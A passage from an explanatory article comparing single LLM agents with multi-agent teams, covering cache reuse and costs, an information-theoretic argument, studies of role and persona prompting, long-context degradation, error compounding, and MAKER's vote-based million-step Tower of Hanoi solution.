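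Separate agents can share stored computation too. *MORTIS* (2026) describes a program with four kinds of call that all use the same text but put different instructions before it, so none can reuse another's stored computation. Moving the shared text to the front fixes this. If the documentation came first and the role instructions after it, the bill for the tennis club's three agents would also come to about 72,500 tokens. An agent that a developer calls repeatedly can also reuse the stored computation for its own system prompt and tool definitions, as *Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving* (2026) points out. *RelayCaching* (2026) keeps the numbers computed while one agent writes a message and reuses them when the next agent reads it. According to *Unified AI Gateway* (2026), this method reuses more than 80% of the stored computation and cuts the wait for the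 first token by a factor of up to 4.7.

A single agent can even need more tokens than a team. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), the single agent carried every role's instructions in every call and used roughly four times as many input tokens as a team that loaded only the relevant instructions. With the reasoning model o4-mini, the single agent scored slightly higher than the team (0.932 against 0.904), and with GPT-4.1 it scored about the same (0.655 against 0.661). Xu and colleagues' agent avoids most of the extra tokens because it adds each role's instructions only when that role's turn comes.

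### Scores and costs when one agent plays every role

Xu and colleagues took their teams from two programs that design workflows automatically. The older program, AFlow, repeatedly changes a workflow, tests it and builds on the better versions. Their own program, OneFlow, searches in a similar way but uses two models, one to propose changes and one to make them cheaper. OneFlow tends to produce fewer agents with longer system prompts. GPT-4o mini, a small model, carried out each workflow both as a team and as a single agent in one conversation. The scores below are percentages, averaged over three runs.

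| Benchmark | AFlow, team | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, team | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |
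| Total cost of the six | $6.28 | $4.09 | $2.14 | $1.71 |

With OneFlow's compact workflows, the single agent did at least as well as the team on all six benchmarks. With AFlow's workflows, it scored 3.7 points lower than the team on HotpotQA and about two points lower on both DROP and MATH. These gaps are larger than the variation between runs, so saying that the single agent "matches the team" slightly overstates its results with AFlow.

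Putting everything into one conversation cut the cost by 35% for AFlow and 20% for OneFlow. Switching from AFlow's teams to OneFlow's cut it by 66%, so most of the total saving came from a simpler plan rather than from removing the separate agents.

The dollar figures for the single agent are also estimates. Xu and colleagues could not control the cache of a commercial model, so they counted each token of the final conversation once, as if rereading were free. They could measure the effect of caching on Qwen3 8B, an open model that they ran on HumanEval. With AFlow, the single agent scored 90.5% against the team's 86.8% and took about as long (54 seconds against 55). With OneFlow, it scored 87.4% against 87.0%, but took 4.8 seconds instead of 4.3 and solved 1.7 problems a second instead of 2.5. Reusing the cache roughly made up for the single agent's longer inputs but did not make it clearly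 faster.

On TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks that require tools, the single agent matched the teams' success rates and again cost less.

The proposition doesn't apply to mixed-model teams, because one model cannot exactly imitate another and two models cannot share a KV cache. Xu and colleagues tried one such team, in which AFlow combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. It averaged 79.5% over the six benchmarks and cost $6.40, while the single agent with OneFlow's workflow on GPT-4o mini averaged 79.4% and cost $1.71. The mixed team did better on DROP (85.5% against 81.7%) and worse on HumanEval (87.0% against 92.1%). A OneFlow team that ran entirely on Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 80.4%. This is weak evidence about mixing models, since the workflows came from different design programs and Xu and colleagues say that the mixed one was not well optimised.

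GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in 2024 and Qwen3 8B in 2025, and all three are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might be better at keeping the roles separate in a long conversation, or might not need the workflow at all.

Xu and colleagues reported costs but did not hold them equal. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) also reports costs without holding them equal. It compares seven configurations on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1 and finds gains on some tasks and losses on others. Tran and Kiela set equal budgets and gave a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do better.

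### The argument from lost information

Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, *C* everything the single agent has in its context, including its earlier reasoning, and *M* the messages that the members of a team pass on. The team produces *M* from *C*, so *M* cannot contain any information about the answer that *C* lacks. This is the data processing inequality:

*I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)*

*I(Y; X)* is the mutual information between *Y* and *X*, which measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*.

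Tran and Kiela apply this to error rates. An agent with the whole context *C* could write the same messages *M* itself, use any method that gets the answer from them, and be wrong equally often. The lowest possible error rate with *C* is therefore no higher than with *M*. For example, if the planner leaves the juniors' rule out of the specification, only an agent that still has the club's request can recover it.

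*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a similar theorem from an earlier version of *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026). Under this theorem, no network of agents can do better than one ideal decision maker with access to the same information, unless the network gets new information from outside.

Both arguments are about ideal readers. The inequality has no term for tokens, so it cannot by itself show that a single agent wins at an equal token budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses the same inequality to show that agents with identical evidence cannot give one another new information, but adds that this does not show whether debate or independent attempts work better with equal resources. A real model often gets more out of a text when it does more computation, and exchanging messages is one way to do more. Similarly,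 chess players benefit from discussing a position even though the board contains all the information needed to find the best move.

Tran and Kiela allow for a related problem, that models don't make full use of a long or confusing context. The single agent then effectively works from a damaged version of *C*. The inequality ranks the full context above both the damaged context and the team's messages, but it doesn't rank those two against each other. If the damage is bad enough, the team could do better.

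### Results at equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested this on two sets of multi-hop questions, FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue. They used Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The single agent and each of the five team designs had the same allowance of thinking tokens, which a team's workers shared. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over all four models and both sets of questions.

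| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel-roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

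The single agent has the highest average from 500 tokens up. Its lead over the parallel-roles team is 3.7 points at 1,000 tokens and 0.3 at 10,000.

Of the systems in the study, the ensemble is the most like a parallel-roles team without the roles, because its workers also receive the whole question and work independently. The team with roles scored almost five points higher than the ensemble at 1,000 tokens, but about the same at 10,000. Roles may help a little when each worker has few tokens, but the comparison does not isolate their effect, because the ensemble also used a higher temperature and a judge that had to pick one answer.

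Tran and Kiela also read the models' reasoning to see where the single agent and the sequential team went wrong. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, both were right on 265 questions, only the single agent on 124, and only the team on 72. On the 72, the team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. On the 124, the team's reasoning had often drifted away from the question, and in 23 of them the correct answer appeared somewhere in that reasoning but not in the final answer. The theoretical argument predicts this loss, although the single agent also dropped a correct answer in 9 of the 72.

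In a separate test without a token limit, the single agent and the sequential team scored almost the same on the newest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview (49.1% and 48.9%). So the sequential team did not overtake the single agent as models improved.

### When the teams caught up

Debate and the sequential design scored higher than the single agent in 32 of 96 comparisons, by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count. Tran and Kiela's scores show that half of the 32 came at the 100-token limit, which leaves models hardly any room to reason. All but one of the other 16 involved a Gemini model.

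The Gemini results are hard to interpret because Google treats a thinking budget as a guide rather than a strict limit. With 100 tokens allowed on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% as a sequential team and 36.8% as a single agent, but the reported thinking tokens were 281 for the team and 84 for the single agent. On MuSiQue with the same model, debate did best. At 1,000 tokens it scored 44.4%, against about 41% for the single agent, even with a longer prompt meant to make the agent think more. But the debaters produced about 760 tokens of visible reasoning, compared with about 390 for the single agent without the longer prompt. Teams may have done well on Gemini because their multiple calls used more computation under the same nominal budget.

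High limits raise a similar problem for the other models, because an agent can stop before it reaches its limit. When Qwen3-30B answered FRAMES questions, the parallel-roles team scored 27.1% and the single agent 26.3% under the same 10,000-token limit. The team used an average of 4,850 thinking tokens, almost four times the single agent's 1,307.

To test the prediction about damaged contexts, Tran and Kiela corrupted the reasoning of Qwen3-30B before it wrote its answer. When they replaced 30% of the reasoning tokens with random ones, the single agent still beat the sequential team, 24.3% to 21.7%. At 70%, the team beat the single agent, 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the words also put the team slightly ahead, but deleting 70% or adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences did not. These results support the idea that a team can win when a single agent's reasoning becomes unreliable, but they don't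 show how often that happens in ordinary use, since real contexts rarely contain 70% random tokens.

Wider evidence supports the main result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed 516 team configurations from nine studies, including Tran and Kiela's. In 356 of them, at least one single-agent method did as well or better without using more of the resources being compared. Teams did better in 51, and the remaining 109 could not be decided. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, so these counts are weak evidence of how often teams help in general.

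### Long tasks, tools and restricted information

Most of the tasks in both studies were short. Even AFlow's most demanding teams, on the MATH benchmark, read only about 11,000 tokens per problem, whereas an agent that works on a whole software project may need to read far more. Anchan and Sen point out that the case for a single agent assumes the agent's accuracy does not fall as its context grows. When they had a small open model track an account's balance over 20 transactions, a single agent got the final balance right 49% of the time, while a chain of agents with fresh contexts got it right 64% of the time.

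Tran and Kiela gave their agents no tools. The theoretical argument applies less directly to agents that have them, because a tool can supply information that was not in the original context. A single agent with the same tools can get that information too, but it must take its steps in order within one conversation, while a team can save time by running several slow tools at once. The simulation proposition does not account for that saving, because it covers what the transcript contains and not how long it takes to produce.

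Both studies also let the single agent see everything. When that is possible, splitting the evidence among agents can greatly reduce accuracy. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong candidate, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. One agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time, but the five agents were right only 18.2% of the time after a debate, below the 25% expected from guessing. When agents with divided facts voted without talking, using almost the same resources, they were right 1% of the time. Debate was therefore better than no contact, but probably not because the agents pooled their facts, since they scored 24.8% when they received messages about unrelated questions instead.

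A single agent can't do the whole team's work if no agent is allowed to see everything, for example because the records belong to different firms. The developer then has to decide what each agent should report. Ao and colleagues study this case in the current version of their paper. In their example, a service centre has its own staff for eleven of twelve appointments and needs one outside provider for the last. Each specialist agent can see the records for one appointment and can send only a short report to a coordinator. It could report whether one particular provider is free, and a "yes" would complete the plan at once. If it instead reports whether any provider is free, a "yes" is more likely, but the coordinator still has to open the record to find out which provider is free.

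Ao and colleagues prove that the best arrangement can give these two reporting jobs to different specialists even when the specialists are identical in every way. Splitting the jobs can be worthwhile just because each specialist can pass on only a small part of what it has read.

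## What a role description changes

The system prompt for the tester in the tennis club's team might be only "you are an expert software tester". Those words can change the model's output without changing its weights, because the probability of every token depends on the text before it.

### How a few words could help

A role description may help the model recall relevant material. Its training text includes the work of both experts and beginners, and mentioning an expert might make expert-like text more probable. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation*, call this "knowledge recall". They expect a second effect in teams, "perspective synthesis", where agents with different expert roles contribute different views. Recall should matter most when the task gives few hints about the knowledge it needs. A question about chest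 pain already points to medicine, so calling the model a doctor may not add much.

A role can also narrow the goal. A security tester would probably try to book a court without logging in, while a usability tester might check whether older members can read the buttons. The same model can do both, but the instruction "test the booking page" doesn't specify which matters more. A role can also set a standard for the output. "Senior reviewer" suggests a list of specific faults rather than a remark that the code looks fine.

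A developer can get the narrower goal and the higher standard without a job title by writing "check that only members can book" or "give the line number of each fault". The title is shorthand for such instructions, and it works only if the model fills in the details the developer had in mind.

In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 5, Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Andrew Ng argued for prompting one model in several roles, partly because each role narrows the goal. He thought that models with long context windows still understood long, complex inputs unevenly, and might do better if they focused on one thing at a time. His sample prompt describes the model as an expert in clear, efficient code, which also directs it to prioritise those qualities over others, such as scalability and security. He also noted that many developers were getting good results, and that multiple agents had outperformed a single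 agent in published tests.

Perhaps the most important reason, in Ng's view, is that thinking in roles helps developers split up a task, much as managers split a project among people with different jobs. This would be true even if the titles had no effect on the output. But Ng found the quality of multi-agent work hard to predict, especially when agents interact freely and have several tools.

### Software companies made of agents

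Two well-known systems from 2023 copied the job titles of software firms. One of them, *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), used a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality assurance engineer. Besides a title, each agent had a goal, constraints and a fixed output format. The product manager could search the web and wrote a requirements document. The architect turned this into a list of files, data structures and interfaces, the project manager assigned the work, and the engineer wrote the code and ran it.

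Hong and colleagues measured the effect of the roles by leaving some out on two tasks. When the engineer worked alone, its programs scored 1.0 on a scale from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless), and people had to make 10 corrections. Adding a product manager raised the score to 2.0 and reduced the corrections to 6.5. With the architect and project manager as well, the score was 4.0 and the corrections fell to 2.5, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39.

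Two tasks are very few. Besides, leaving out the architect takes away the title, the design step, the document that the engineer would have worked from and the tokens spent on all of it. A single agent with instructions to write requirements and a design before coding might have improved just as much. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, list MetaGPT among the studies that had no control condition without personas. (A persona is the character or expert that a prompt tells the model to be.)

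Hong and colleagues also measured the effect of having the engineer run its code. The engineer wrote tests for its own program, ran them, and tried again up to three times if they failed. This raised the pass rate by 4.2 points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, without involving a second agent in the testing or retries.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of role descriptions. Its agents included a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester, all running on ChatGPT-3.5. The agents worked in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Qian and colleagues removed the roles from every system prompt but kept the agents and the sequence of conversations. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. A quality score that multiplies completeness, ability to run and similarity to the request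 fell from 0.395 to 0.221. Even stopping after the first draft of the code lowered this score less, to 0.251.

This is the best early evidence that role descriptions matter, but these descriptions also contained instructions that could be given without a job title. The programmer's description included an instruction to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote command-line programs. The reviewer's description called for a careful reviewer who looks for bugs, and without it the reviewer's comments stayed general.

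The two papers also disagree about which system is better. Hong and colleagues gave MetaGPT's programs 3.75 out of 4 and ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, against 41% of MetaGPT's. The papers used different tasks and measures, so it is hard to draw conclusions about the job titles from either comparison.

Some recent papers still remove whole agents. When *TraceDev* (2026) dropped the agent that checks whether the code covers all the requirements, coverage fell from 54.8% to 39.9%, but this removed both the check and the title, so the drop can't be attributed to the title alone. *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (2026) removes one mechanism at a time and uses a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The full system solved 97.0% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared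 with 93.8% without feedback from running the code. Removing that feedback also lowered the score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, by 8.2 points. Running the code therefore still helps a strong model, whatever the agent's title.

### A title, a plan, a procedure or a tool

In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) separately tested roles as identities, which state who the agent is, and roles as capabilities, which give it a tool or a procedure. "You are a database engineer" is an identity. A checklist for testing payments and access to the tennis club's membership database are capabilities.

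In their test, a single agent on GPT-4o mini wrote programs that learn from a table of data and predict one of its columns, such as the star rating in a set of Yelp data. Orogat and colleagues ran the programs and scored the predictions. They gave the agent one of the following:

- a title alone: data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer;
- a title, and a plan that the agent first wrote for itself;
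- a written procedure based on how expert data scientists work;
- a tool that reports the type of each column, how many different values it has and how many are missing, but not what to do about them.

They also ran each version without a title. The table shows F1 scores, which combine how often the program is right when it predicts a category with the share of that category's true members it finds. A perfect score is 100. The ranges cover the four titles.

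| What the agent received | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Title | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| Own plan, no title | 37.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 65.0 |
| Own plan and title | 37.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 65.0–66.0 |
| Procedure, no title | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Procedure and title | 64.3–67.0 | 38.8–40.3 | 100.0 | 94.5–95.0 |
| Data tool, no title | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
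| Data tool and title | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

A title alone made almost no difference, and neither did a plan. The scores are so similar that the model probably wrote nearly the same program each time. The procedure greatly improved three of the four results, even without a title. The jump to near-perfect scores on Yelp and Volkert is slightly suspicious, because a program can also score that well if information about the test answers leaks into its training data. Other tasks may not show gains that large.

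The tool helped on WiFi, where the agent seems to have lacked information about the data. On EU-IT, it lowered the score from 35.0 to 25.6 when the agent had no title and to 18.7 when its title was "engineer". Orogat and colleagues think the tool's report drew the model towards columns it could not use well. The tool changed little on Yelp and Volkert, where the agent needed a better method.

The titles seem to matter more once the agent has the tool. The "engineer" scored 13.9 points higher than the untitled agent on WiFi and 6.9 points lower on EU-IT. Perhaps a title affects what the agent does with new information, but Orogat and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the differences could easily be chance.

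### Expert titles and factual accuracy

Researchers have tested expert titles far more often on exam questions than on teams. The usual starting point is a study by Zheng and colleagues (2024), which tested 162 roles, according to *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026). *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that Zheng's team found that personas in system prompts do not reliably improve factual answers.

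Later studies mostly agree that the average effect on accuracy is small, but they disagree about its direction. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. An expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best result was with Llama 3.1 70B, which improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none when given moderately specialised personas, such as an expert in ancient history. With very narrow experts, such as one in Minoan civilisation, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11%.

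In one study, giving models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. That figure is based on the worst result among several names and colours, so a typical name does less harm. But the effect makes small benefits from role titles harder to interpret, because a title can also change the output for reasons unrelated to expertise.

Hu and colleagues found a clearer loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona makes the model prioritise following instructions over recalling facts, which is plausible, but the scores can't establish it.

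On open-ended tasks, which another model graded out of ten, expert personas raised the average grade by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology questions, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues think the gains come mainly from tone and format. For instance, an email asking for feedback on a report, written with a writing-expert persona, had a subject line and specific questions, and scored 9 instead of 7.

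Two of the models in the study had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. Every persona improved these two models' answers in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert in the right field did no better than a random one. The improvement seems to have come from the extra text rather than the expertise it described.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains from expert roles. It covers 20 models, none of them trained to reason at length. With a role, Gemma 3 12B rose from 23% to 67% on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five possible answers. But 23% is close to what guessing would give, and the same model solved more than 85% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K without a role. The scoring program takes the first text that fits the expected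 answer format, so the role may mostly have changed how the model presented its answers. On GSM8K, where the model writes a number, the best role added 1.8 points. There were also large losses, such as Phi-4's fall from 73% to 40% on the science questions in OpenBookQA.

Unlike these studies, Xu, Li and colleagues tested a team, using three agents on a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave the team expertise in mathematics, finance, medicine or law and tested it on questions in four fields. Each agent received the previous agent's full answer and only the final answers of any earlier agents.

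| Questions | Team with matching expertise | Best team with other expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 76.4% |
| Business | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Health | 30.4% | 28.9% |
| Law | 20.8% | 19.2% |

Matching the agents' roles to the field raised scores by about a point and a half in three fields and lowered them by about a point in business, where the mathematicians did best. These figures compare matching roles only with mismatched ones. If the "lawyer" role makes a model worse at health questions, the medical team would score higher even if its own role had no effect.

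The same study compares teams divided by field of knowledge with teams divided into a solver, a critic and a coordinator. The teams divided by field scored 1.25% higher in relative terms, even though every copy of the model has the same medical and legal knowledge. For most of these scores, the difference is well under one percentage point, which is too small to favour either way of dividing the work.

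### Combining roles inside one model

A team can use several roles on one question, but its agents have to exchange messages. *One Model, Many Minds* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the roles inside the model, using a method called Mixture of Roles (MoRe).

As a model processes text, each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as its activations. Adding another list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations can push the model towards a certain behaviour without changing its weights. MoRe works as follows:

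1. It starts with written descriptions of a mathematician, a software engineer, a data scientist, a logician, a teacher, a skeptic and a doctor.
2. For each role, the developers run the model on the same questions with and without the description. The average difference between the activations at a middle layer becomes the role's steering vector.
3. They add further vectors that begin as mixtures of these seven, and adjust all of them through training.
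4. When a question arrives, a small network called a router scores the vectors for that question, picks a few and gives each one a weight.
5. The software adds the weighted combination to the activations of the question's last token, and the model writes its answer in one go.

If *eₙ* is a vector and *wₙ* its weight, the combination is *v* = Σ*wₙeₙ*. The activations *h* then become

*h′ = h + α(‖h‖/‖v‖)v*

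The fraction scales the vector to the length of *h*, and α sets how much of it to add. If α is 0.1, the change is a tenth as long as *h*. For a hard algebra problem, the router might give a weight of 0.7 to the vector that began as the mathematician and 0.3 to the one that began as the skeptic.

Zeng and colleagues tested MoRe on five sets of questions in general knowledge, mathematics and medicine. These are the average accuracies:

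| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 65.9% | 69.7% |
| One written role (average of seven) | 66.6% | 69.8% |
| ActAdd, the best other single-agent method | 68.4% | 70.5% |
| MoRe | 69.3% | 71.5% |
| Team: AutoGen | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| Team: DyLAN | 67.4% | 69.2% |
| Team: debate | 68.6% | 71.6% |
| Team: AgentVerse | 69.3% | 72.4% |

MoRe did about as well as the best team on Llama and slightly worse than two of the teams on Qwen, while using roughly a twentieth of the teams' tokens. It needs access to the model's activations, so developers can't use it with a model they can only reach through a provider's interface.

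The comparison is not entirely fair to the teams, which relied on prompts. Zeng and colleagues trained MoRe's vectors and router, partly with rewards suited to the question types in these benchmarks. Some of the gain did not depend on this training, since an even mixture of the original role vectors already beat the model without a role. But adjusting the vectors helped more than letting the router choose among fixed ones, and after adjustment, a vector that originally represented a doctor may no longer represent anything similar.

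The results for the individual written roles also cast doubt on the idea that a title works mainly by helping the model recall knowledge. On medical exam questions, the doctor's role raised Llama's accuracy from 60.0% to 64.8%, but the skeptic's role raised it almost as much, to 64.2%. On competition mathematics, Llama scored 52.6% without a role, 58.4% with the mathematician's role and 58.8% with the doctor's. The word "doctor" probably didn't help the model recall any mathematics. But the doctor's description also includes instructions to list possible explanations and rule them out one by one, and the skeptic's includes instructions to look for counterexamples and check the result another way. Either these methods or the extra text is a more likely cause of the gains.

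### How much of the gain comes from the title

Orogat and colleagues' scores allow a rough separation of the procedure's effect from the title's. The procedure's effect is the score with the procedure but no title, minus the score with the task alone. The title's effect is any further change in score when the agent also has a title.

| | Effect of the procedure | Further effect of a title |
|---|---|---|
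| WiFi | +29.7 | −2.7 to 0 |
| EU-IT | +1.8 | +2.0 to +3.5 |
| Yelp | +54.1 | +4.0 |
| Volkert | +29.3 | −0.1 to +0.4 |

So where the gain was large, the procedure accounted for at least nine-tenths of it. On EU-IT the title seems to have contributed more than the procedure, but both effects are small and come from single runs. In the persona studies, a title alone also usually changes accuracy by a few points at most, in either direction. The much larger changes that Khan and colleagues report are probably due in large part to answer formats.

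Nearly all of these tests used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may need titles even less, because they already default to expert-style answers. But Hu and colleagues found that models with more training in following system prompts reacted more strongly to personas, for better and for worse.

A title may still be worth including for tone or format, and it takes only a few tokens. A developer can check whether it has any effect by deleting it, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and running the same tests several times. For the tennis club's tester, a list of booking rules to check and the ability to run the page are likely to matter much more than the words "expert software tester". A single agent could use both without a separate tester, for example by loading the list as a skill when it is ready to test.

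## Splitting a task across separate contexts

An agent that loads a checklist as a skill keeps the checklist out of its context until the checklist is needed. This helps because models use a long or cluttered context less effectively than a short, relevant one. A second agent can also help because it has its own context.

### What goes wrong in a long context

To choose its next token, a model gives each earlier token a weight in a calculation called attention. The weights add up to one, so any weight on irrelevant text leaves less for relevant text. Suppose the tennis club's rule about juniors gets a score of 10,000, every irrelevant token gets a score of 1, and the model divides each score by the total to get its weight. The rule gets 91% of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only 9% among 100,000. Real models do many such calculations for every token and can learn to give irrelevant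 text extremely low scores, so relevant text may lose much less weight than this.

Some text does more harm than its length suggests. An abandoned draft of the booking form looks much like the current one, so the coder may copy a field name that no longer exists. Models also choose tools less well once the prompt contains 30 to 50 tool definitions, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, a German summary of advice from Anthropic. If each definition takes 300 tokens, fifty of them fill only 1.5% of a million-token window, so an agent's tool choices can get worse long before the window is full.

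A model's own mistakes are another kind of harmful text. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task, so that any failure had to come from carrying out the plan. The models made more mistakes when their context contained mistakes from earlier turns, and the length of the context alone did not explain this. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering had less of it. One plausible cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so earlier errors make further errors more likely. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the effect may be weaker in late 2026 than it was in these tests.

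*United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) applies cognitive load theory, a theory from educational psychology about the limits of human working memory, to coordination among models. The comparison is imperfect because people can hold only a few new items in mind at once, while a model can look back at every word in its context. A model's difficulty is more in finding the relevant information when that context is very long.

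### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99% accurate per step has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that, because of this compounding, a small gain on short tasks can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

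Suppose a check after each step catches nine mistakes in ten and the agent repairs them before going on. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. This assumes that steps are independent, that every repair works and that the check never rejects a correct step. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time, using invented numbers.

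| Check and repair | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| No check | 37% |
| The check catches nine mistakes in ten, and every repair works | 90% |
| The same, but repaired mistakes stay in the context, and the first one triples the error rate from then on | 85% |
| The check catches nine mistakes in ten, but only half the repairs work | 58% |
| Every repair works, but the check also rejects 5% of correct steps, and one in ten of these needless repairs breaks the step | 55% |

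Errors that are not independent can also raise the completion rate. If the agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, it still averages 99% per step, but it completes 57% of the 100-step tasks without any check because its errors are concentrated in the harder half.

Most of the gain in the table comes from the check, which a single agent can use just as well as a team. The tennis club's coder could run the booking page after every change. Giving the repaired page to a new agent, without the record of what went wrong, raises the figure from 85% to 90%. The size of that increase depends on the invented tripling, but an experimenter could measure it by keeping the check and changing only what the next agent sees.

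### MAKER and the million-step puzzle

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes both ideas to the extreme. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a stopping place and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. An agent that got 99% of moves right would have less than a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ chance of finishing without an error.

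MAKER works roughly as follows:

1. The software cuts the task into the smallest possible subtasks. If a task has *s* steps and each subtask has *m* of them, MAKER sets *m* = 1, so every move is a subtask.
2. Each subtask goes to the model in a separate call, with a fresh context that holds what the model needs for that move.
3. The software throws away any output whose form suggests trouble, such as one that runs on far too long, and asks again. The paper calls this "red-flagging".
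4. The software collects several answers for the same move and takes a vote.
5. The winning move changes the position of the discs, and the new position goes into the next call.

The paper acknowledges that a million separate calls create a million places where the task can fail. It argues that small subtasks also make it possible to correct errors at every step, which can't be done inside one enormous call.

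A simple voting rule shows how much this can help. The software keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, votes are independent, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move, which is the worst case. The right move then wins with probability

*1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)*

The table takes *p* as 99%.

| Lead needed | Wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect 20-disc solution |
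|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically none |
| 2 votes | about 1 in 9,800 | practically none |
| 3 votes | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

When a move must lead by four votes to be chosen, each move takes 4.1 votes on average, or about 4.3 million calls for the whole puzzle. With one vote per move, the system would make about a quarter as many calls but would almost certainly fail, whereas with the four-vote lead it nearly always solves the puzzle.

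Voting on complete solutions would not have this effect, because none of the attempts would be right. Only half the attempts would be right with subtasks of 69 moves, while nearly all are right with one move per subtask.

Voting helps only if the model is usually right about each move. If it is right 40% of the time on some move, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a correct decision to about 16%. Copies of a model may also share a mistake, in which case extra votes add little. Red-flagging is partly a defence against this because, according to the paper, badly formed outputs probably carry a higher risk of correlated errors.

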